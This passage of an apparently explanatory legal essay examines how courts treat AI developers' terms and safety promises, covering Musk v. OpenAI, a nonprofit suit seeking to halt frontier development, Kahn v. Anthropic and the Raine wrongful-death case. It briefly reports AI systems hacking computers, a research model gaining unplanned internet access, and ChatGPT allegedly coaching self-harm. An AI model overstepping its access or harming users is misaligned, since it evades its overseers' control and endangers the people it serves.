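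X did not sue for defamation, which would have required it to show that the reports were false. Judge Charles Breyer, who had let Craigslist's CFAA claim against 3Taps go ahead in 2013, dismissed the case in March 2024. He concluded that X was trying to punish the centre for what it had published. X could not recover the lost advertising spending for a breach of its terms, because the advertisers had left over the reports, not the scraping. He applied a California statute that allows early dismissal of suits aimed at speech on public issues and makes the plaintiff pay the defendant's legal fees. X appealed.

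An AI developer could try the same approach against an evaluator that broke its usage policy and then published an embarrassing report. Breyer's reasoning would help the evaluator in California. But not every state has a statute like California's, and a small laboratory might withdraw its report long before a judge considered the point. That could happen even if the terms are as unenforceable as Henderson and Lemley believe, because a researcher who receives a lawyer's letter doesn't know how the case would end.

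In 2024 Shayne Longpre, Peter Henderson and colleagues proposed a safe harbour for people who test AI systems. They asked developers to promise not to sue researchers who act in good faith and follow accepted rules for reporting what they find, and not to suspend those researchers' accounts. An independent reviewer would help decide who qualifies. More than a hundred researchers and other experts signed an open letter in support. The proposal relies on review and reporting rules because people who want to misuse a model will also call themselves researchers.

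A developer can withdraw a safe harbour of this kind because it is a promise in the developer's own terms. A statute would last longer, but federal authorities have been reluctant. In October 2024 the Copyright Office recommended against an exemption from section 1201 of the DMCA for research on bias and other flaws in AI systems. It reasoned that the researchers' difficulties came mostly from the companies' control over their own platforms rather than from section 1201.

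The distillation bill could increase the risk for some safety researchers. Officials may infer a hostile purpose from the volume and pattern of queries and the coordinated use of several accounts, and a large safety test can look much the same. The bill's definition of an attack requires an intention to build or improve another model, so a tester who only publishes scores would not meet it. But safety researchers also train models on other models' outputs, for example to build a filter that recognises harmful answers. A foreign researcher who did this against the developer's terms would meet the definition unless the developer gave permission, even if the work exposed a fault in the developer's own model. The experts 何 cites want the bill to protect safety research explicitly.

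## Suits that ask courts to enforce safety promises

Developers also promise the public that they will build AI for the benefit of humanity, test models before release, or withhold models that are too dangerous. A few plaintiffs have asked judges to enforce such promises, or to stop dangerous work regardless of any promise. The largest of these cases, Elon Musk's suit against OpenAI, went to trial in 2026 and ended without a decision on whether OpenAI had broken its promises.

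### Musk's founding agreement

Musk founded OpenAI in 2015 with Sam Altman, now its chief executive, Greg Brockman, now its president, and the computer scientist Ilya Sutskever. OpenAI was then a nonprofit research laboratory, and Musk gave it $38 million. By 2017 the founders were arguing over how to raise billions of dollars and whether Musk would control any for-profit company they created to do so, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* (2026). Musk left the board in February 2018. In 2019 OpenAI set up a for-profit subsidiary that limited investors' returns to 100 times their investment, and Microsoft became one of its first investors.

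Musk first sued OpenAI in a California state court in February 2024, with breach of contract as his main claim. He alleged a "Founding Agreement" under which OpenAI would develop artificial general intelligence as a nonprofit for the benefit of humanity and would publish its technology unless safety required otherwise. He had no signed document and pieced the agreement together from OpenAI's certificate of incorporation and from emails, including one in which he answered Altman's plan for the laboratory with "Agree on all". OpenAI replied that no such agreement existed. Musk withdrew the suit in June, the day before a judge was due to hear OpenAI's request to dismiss it.

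On August 5, 2024, Musk sued again in federal court, and he later added Microsoft as a defendant and many more claims. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers dismissed some of the claims and postponed others. In March 2025 she refused to block OpenAI's planned restructuring before trial, partly because she thought the evidence was evenly balanced on whether Musk's gifts carried enforceable conditions. In its *Notice of Motion and Motion for Summary Judgment* (2025), OpenAI asked her that October to reject four claims: breach of charitable trust, constructive fraud, fraud and unjust enrichment. None was a contract claim, and the two fraud claims were also out of the case by the time the trial opened on April 27, 2026.

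A charitable trust arises when someone hands over property for a particular charitable purpose and the recipient accepts it on that basis, which obliges the recipient to use it for that purpose. This claim suited Musk better than a contract claim because he did not have to prove that the founders had agreed on a full set of terms. He still had to prove that he gave the money for a purpose specific enough to enforce, and he relied on many of the same emails. OpenAI argued that his donations were too general to create a trust and that he had known of the plans for a for-profit company. Associated Press' *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports that OpenAI also said there was never a promise to remain a nonprofit forever.

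### A verdict about timing

Musk had three years to sue for breach of charitable trust, so his claim had to have arisen after August 5, 2021. OpenAI argued that it was much older, because his direct donations had stopped in 2017 and the for-profit subsidiary dated from 2019. Musk answered that the breach was not complete, or that he did not know of it, until Microsoft's $10 billion investment in 2023 removed the cap on profits. Gonzalez Rogers twice declined to decide herself whether he had sued in time because the answer depended on disputed facts, according to Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026).

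On May 18, 2026, nine jurors took less than two hours to decide unanimously that both claims came too late. They answered only the first question on the verdict form. The jury was advisory, so the judge could have decided differently, but she immediately accepted its finding and dismissed both claims, along with the claim that Microsoft had aided the breach.

Musk said the same day that he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, and called the verdict "a calendar technicality". The judge hinted that he may have difficulty on appeal, because when the deadline to sue passed is a question of fact (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*). Appeals courts seldom overturn a jury on the facts. Ninth Circuit appeals often take more than a year, and even a win for Musk would probably lead to another trial rather than a ruling on OpenAI's conduct.

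OpenAI's lead trial lawyer, William Savitt, argued that the verdict was substantive because Musk had saved up his claims to use against a competitor. Time limits do exist to discourage that kind of delay. OpenAI raised billions of dollars after 2019, and its investors needed to know that a donor could not undo the arrangement years later.

Time limits on lawsuits fit badly with promises about the distant future. If Musk had sued in 2019, OpenAI could have answered that the nonprofit still governed its subsidiary, that profits were capped and that he had lost nothing. He waited until the change was unmistakable, and by then the time limit had passed. *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost* (Murray and Andhov, 2026) traces how gradual the change was, from the partial release of the language model GPT-2 in 2019 to the paid, closed GPT-3 a year later and the restructuring of 2025. Safety promises often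 erode in the same way, which makes it hard to say when a plaintiff should have sued.

### What the trial exposed

The jurors never had to weigh much of the evidence they heard. In 2015 Altman asked Musk for $30 million over five years, and Musk replied that governance was critical because he did not want to fund something that went in the wrong direction. Weeks later Altman described a "pure play" nonprofit with a "crystal clear focus" on developing AI safely and distributing it widely. Brockman had written in his journal that it would be "morally bankrupt" to start a for-profit and cut Musk out, and he told the court that his stake in OpenAI was worth about $30 billion. Musk's lawyers also showed that Altman owned more than $1.65 billion of shares in other companies, some of which had signed multibillion-dollar deals with OpenAI.

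The evidence embarrassed Musk as well. Altman and Brockman testified that he had demanded control of OpenAI, stopped funding it when they refused, and tried to merge it into Tesla.

Two former directors, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, described how the nonprofit's board dismissed Altman in November 2023. He returned within days, and they lost their seats. The board had used the power meant to keep OpenAI to its mission, and Murray and Andhov conclude that commercial interests overrode that mechanism. The trial put sworn testimony about the episode on the public record, which probably would not have happened without a lawsuit.

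The jurors heard very little about AI safety. Gonzalez Rogers repeatedly stopped both sides from offering evidence on AI risk, and she would not let the lawyers respond when jurors asked about it. She told the lawyers that the case was about an alleged breach of trust, not about AI damaging humanity. She also pointed out the irony that Musk was building his own for-profit AI company.

The remedies Musk wanted were also about money and control. His damages expert traced $134 billion of OpenAI's value to his donations, about $3,500 for every dollar he gave. Musk wanted the damages to go to OpenAI's charitable arm. He also asked the judge to remove Altman from the board and undo the for-profit structure. A complete victory would have changed who owned and ran OpenAI but would not have required the company to test any model or delay any release.

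### Who else could have sued

The state normally enforces a charitable trust on behalf of the public, which benefits from it. Under California's Corporations Code, the attorney general, the charity, its officers and directors, and people with a contractual or property interest in the assets can sue. The attorney general can also authorise a private person to sue. Musk was no longer a director, so he had to rely on his position as a donor. The attorney general has ten years to sue over a breach of charitable trust, compared with Musk's three, so California could have challenged the 2019 subsidiary as late as 2029.

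California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, declined to join Musk's suit in 2025, and his office said it did not see how the case served the public interest. He and Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, negotiated with OpenAI instead. In September 2025, the consumer group Public Citizen wrote to both attorneys general, asking them to reject a plan that would give the nonprofit a $100 billion stake in the company.

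The attorneys general allowed the restructuring that October, with conditions. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation and holds 26 percent of the new company, OpenAI Group PBC. Microsoft received 27 percent, and employees and other investors hold the rest. The Foundation appoints the company's directors, who may consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' profits, in safety and security decisions. A committee of the Foundation can stop the release of a model, and its chair may not sit on the company's board. OpenAI must also give Delaware advance notice of significant changes to its governance.

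These conditions address safety much more directly than anything Musk asked for. The attorneys general got them without a trial because OpenAI wanted their consent to the restructuring and the threat of a lawsuit gave them leverage. But the public depends on state officials to enforce the conditions, so a safety researcher who thinks the committee ignored a dangerous model can complain to Bonta or Jennings but cannot sue. The conditions also depend on directors being willing to overrule the company's managers, and the last board that tried this lasted less than a week afterwards. Murray and Andhov think significant deficiencies remain, and they read the Musk verdict as evidence that it is hard for private individuals to enforce a nonprofit's duties.

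### The suit to halt frontier development

On November 12, 2026, four nonprofits asked the San Francisco Superior Court to order five companies to stop developing more advanced models. Public Citizen, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports that the nonprofits rely on California's Unfair Competition Law (UCL), which bars unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. They also accuse the companies of creating a public nuisance, an interference with the health or comfort of the community.

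The complaint emphasizes the executives' own warnings. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026), it quotes Altman's 2015 remark that AI would probably lead to the end of the world, and an estimate by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that there is about a 25 percent chance of things going very badly. Swenson's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026) reports that it also cites cyberattacks and other harmful actions by AI systems. The plaintiffs treat the warnings as admissions that the companies know the danger and are carrying on, so their case does not depend on a broken promise. If this argument succeeds, lawyers will advise executives to say less about risk, much as Reddit's claim over robots.txt gives developers a reason to make fewer public commitments.

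**Standing.** Until 2004 anyone could bring a UCL case on behalf of the public. That year California voters limited private suits to plaintiffs who have "lost money or property" because of the practice they are challenging. In *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), the California Supreme Court held that an organisation can meet this test if it diverts staff time to respond to a practice that threatens its mission, as long as the work was not preparation for the lawsuit. The nonprofits can point to their campaigning on AI. But they will have to connect that spending to particular practices, which is easier for a system that has already hacked a website than for a superintelligence that does not yet exist.

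**Unlawful practices.** A plaintiff can use the UCL to enforce other laws, even some that give private parties no right to sue. The complaint lists five practices it calls unlawful: AI systems that improve themselves recursively, the development of artificial general intelligence or superintelligence, and the release of systems that pose catastrophic risks, hack third-party computers or can escape their developers' control. Of these, hacking most closely matches an existing crime, but the CFAA requires intent, and a developer whose model broke into a computer on its own will argue that it did not intend the break-in. No statute forbids building a superintelligence, so the plaintiffs need to challenge that practice as a public nuisance or under the "unfair" part of the UCL. They may also try to use SB 53 against any developer that departed from its own safety framework.

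California courts disagree about what "unfair" means when the plaintiff is not a competitor. Some weigh the harm to victims against the usefulness of the conduct. Others require the plaintiff to show a violation of a public policy found in a specific law. Still others use the federal test, under which a practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers could not reasonably avoid and that its benefits do not outweigh. The balancing test is best for the nonprofits because it lets them argue that no benefit justifies a risk of extinction. But a trial judge, without a jury, would then have to weigh medical research and economic growth against a disputed probability of disaster. The companies are safer under the test that requires a specific law, since legislators have mostly declined to write one.

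The companies will probably also ask the court to decline the case. California judges can refuse to hear a UCL claim that would make them manage complex economic policy, and this case would require that on an enormous scale. The companies will also say that legislators have already chosen to regulate frontier models without banning them. But this argument works only if a law clearly permits the conduct, and a law that requires a safety report does not obviously permit everything the report describes. They may also argue that the harm is speculative or that the order would restrict speech.

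Even if the court granted an injunction, it would cover only the five companies, so Amazon and the Chinese developers could continue as before. Defendants in California normally have 30 days to respond after receiving a complaint, so a first ruling is unlikely before 2027.

State officials avoid the standing problem because they do not have to show that they lost money. The Florida Attorney General sued OpenAI in June 2026 under the state's law on deceptive and unfair trade practices, and in September asked the judge to bar it from developing new models without outside oversight. That request was still pending in November. Eight states sued OpenAI in October, alleging that ChatGPT had coached users to harm themselves or others. They want penalties and an order barring self-improving models unless the company can ensure that those models are aligned with human values.

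OpenAI told reporters after Florida's September lawsuit that it had paused training of its most capable models. The pause is better explained by an incident in which a research model gained limited internet access. *Managing frontier AI risk*, OpenAI's November account, says the pause followed that incident and ended on October 1. Developers face claims for continuing AI development, but another lawsuit, reported by CBS News, accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI division of illegally agreeing to slow it.

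The nonprofits' 2026 complaint is shorter and more focused than the one in *Cousart v. OpenAI*, a proposed class action over the use of personal data to train ChatGPT. The *Cousart* complaint ran to about 200 pages and covered the dangers of AI in general. In May 2024 Judge Vince Chhabria dismissed it, but let the plaintiffs try again, because its length and irrelevant material made the legal claims nearly impossible to assess, and because many of its grievances were about policy and did not belong in federal court. The nonprofits rely mainly on one statute, ask for one remedy, and filed in state court, where the stricter federal rules on standing do not apply. Their complaint still asks a judge to settle a policy question.

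### Whether a safety framework is a contract

Several developers publish safety frameworks, which describe the dangerous abilities they test for and what they will do if a model has them. Examples are Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. These documents are much more detailed than OpenAI's founding mission, so they might seem easier to enforce.

A contract starts with an offer that someone else can accept. Courts usually treat a public announcement as information or advertising, but in 1893 an English court enforced the Carbolic Smoke Ball Company's promise to pay £100 to anyone who used its remedy as directed and still caught influenza. The company had told readers exactly what to do and had deposited £1,000 to show it was serious. A safety framework describes what the developer will do for everyone, whether or not they buy a subscription. The developer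 does not ask readers to do anything, so they have no obvious way to accept.

Customers have a contract with the developer, but the developer's safety framework is usually not part of it. According to the *Kahn v Anthropic PBC Complaint* (2026), people who open a Claude account tick a box agreeing to Anthropic's consumer terms and its acceptable use policy, which restricts the customer. The box does not mention the Responsible Scaling Policy, which restricts Anthropic.

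Under promissory estoppel, a promise can bind without a contract if somebody reasonably relied on it and lost something as a result. An ordinary chatbot user would struggle to show any loss. An employee who turned down a better-paid job because of a developer's safety commitments would have a stronger case. In 2025, twelve former OpenAI employees told the court in Musk's case how much the nonprofit's control had mattered to people who worked there. A business customer that chose a supplier because of its testing rules might also have a claim.

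Reliance has to be reasonable, and the developers keep the right to change these documents. OpenAI's 2025 framework allows it to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, committed it to pause training if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities, but a revision in February 2026 dropped that unilateral commitment. California law gives companies some freedom to withdraw even promises to their own staff. In *Asmus v. Pacific Bell* (2000), the state's highest court let an employer end an indefinite job security policy, as long as it waited a reasonable time, gave reasonable notice and did not take away benefits already earned. Under the same reasoning, someone might still be able to sue over a breach that happened before the developer changed the policy.

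Customers who overcame these obstacles would still face the limits in the terms of service. OpenAI's consumer terms cap its liability at $100 or the fees paid in the previous twelve months, whichever is higher. They also send most disputes with American users to private arbitration and forbid class actions, so a judge may never hear the complaint. Anthropic's consumer terms send disputes to the courts in San Francisco, which is one reason customers could bring a class action against it there. But California courts will not enforce a waiver of the right to seek an injunction for the public's benefit, and an arbitration clause does not bind a nonprofit that never opened an account. Law360's *ChatGPT Users' Antitrust Suit Against Microsoft Gets Trimmed* reports that a California federal judge would not send claims over Microsoft's cloud deal with OpenAI to arbitration.

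A large customer could avoid most of these obstacles by writing the framework into its own contract, with a right to see test results. Only that customer could then enforce the framework, and the customer could also agree to drop it.

### A promise specific enough to sue on

Subscribers are suing Anthropic over a much more concrete promise in *Kahn v. Anthropic*, the case about how much use the more expensive Claude plans allow. Anthropic advertised its $100 and $200 Max plans as giving five and twenty times more usage than its Pro plan, which cost $17 to $20 a month. The subscribers compared the separate emails that Anthropic had sent to customers on each plan in July 2025:

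| Plan | Weekly hours with the model Sonnet 4, according to Anthropic | Hours implied by the advertised multiple | Actual multiple of Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pro | 40 to 80 | 40 to 80 | 1 |
| Max 5x | 140 to 280 | 200 to 400 | 3.5 |
| Max 20x | 240 to 480 | 800 to 1,600 | 6 |

Anthropic replied that it "never promised" fixed usage rates, according to the title of Law360's *Anthropic Says It 'Never Promised' Fixed Claude Usage Rates*, and that the multiples referred to each five-hour session. Magistrate Judge Alex Tse's November ruling, published as Justia's *ORDER on Motion to Dismiss*, found that subscribers could reasonably expect the multiple to apply to the month because they pay monthly. Anthropic explained the session limits on a page two links away from the main sales pages. *Anthropic must face Claude Max ad claims, report says* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Tse let the breach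 of contract and negligent misrepresentation claims continue. He dismissed the UCL and false advertising claims, with permission to amend.

A Max 20x customer received 30 percent of the advertised hours, so one simple measure of damages is 70 percent of the price, or $140 a month. For 10,000 such customers over a year, that would be $16.8 million. A skipped safety test would cause the same subscribers almost no financial loss, so their contract damages would be tiny even if the danger to the public were great.

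A deception claim suits a broken safety promise better than a contract claim does, because it requires a misleading statement instead of a contract. In *Kwikset v. Superior Court* (2011), the California Supreme Court held that people who bought locks because of a false "Made in U.S.A." label had lost money, even though the locks worked. A customer who paid for Claude because Anthropic falsely said it had tested the model in a certain way could make the same argument. The statement has to be a factual one, such as "We tested this model for cyberattack skills before release", because a court would find "we take safety seriously" too vague. A promise about the future counts as deception only if the company did not intend to keep it or had no reasonable basis for what it implied about the present.

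The remedy would still be a refund or an order to correct the statement. A developer could comply by deleting the sentence without changing its testing. Anthropic's response to the usage complaints shows how easily a company can change its wording. Around the time of the ruling, it replaced the Max 20x plan with Ultra at the same $200 price, and it now advertises ten times Pro's weekly capacity, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic faces lawsuit over Claude Max 20x advertising* (2026). Customers did get more, at least by the weekly measure, and the advertised figure is closer to what they receive. The lawsuit may have contributed, though Anthropic also had commercial reasons to change the plan.

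Investors may become better placed than customers to sue over safety statements. People who buy shares in a public offering can recover losses caused by a materially false statement in the registration filing, usually without proving that they read it. Going public, as Anthropic plans to do, would expose its safety claims to such suits. But investors sue over a fall in the share price, and a company can endanger the public without its share price falling.

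### Terms as a shield

OpenAI has cited its terms of service to defend itself in a wrongful-death suit. Adam Raine, a sixteen-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI and Altman that August, alleging that ChatGPT was a defective product and that OpenAI had been negligent. In November, OpenAI argued that Adam had misused the service. It pointed out that its terms barred anyone under 18 from using ChatGPT without a parent's consent, and prohibited users from using it for self-harm or bypassing its safeguards. It also said that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times.

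These terms are weak as a contract defence. A minor in California can generally cancel a contract, and the parents, who are suing partly for their own loss, may never have accepted the terms. State law also bars companies from using contracts to escape liability for fraud, wilful injury or breaking the law. OpenAI can use the terms more effectively as evidence of misuse, which can reduce the damages in proportion to the user's share of the fault. But the terms also weaken that argument, because misuse defeats a product claim completely only if the maker could not have foreseen it, and a company that writes a rule against using its chatbot for self-harm has plainly foreseen that use.

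The Raines do not have to prove that OpenAI promised them anything, because tort law requires a company to take reasonable care whether or not it has promised to. Even if nobody can enforce a developer's published safety commitments as a contract, a jury can consider its failure to follow them as evidence that it was careless.
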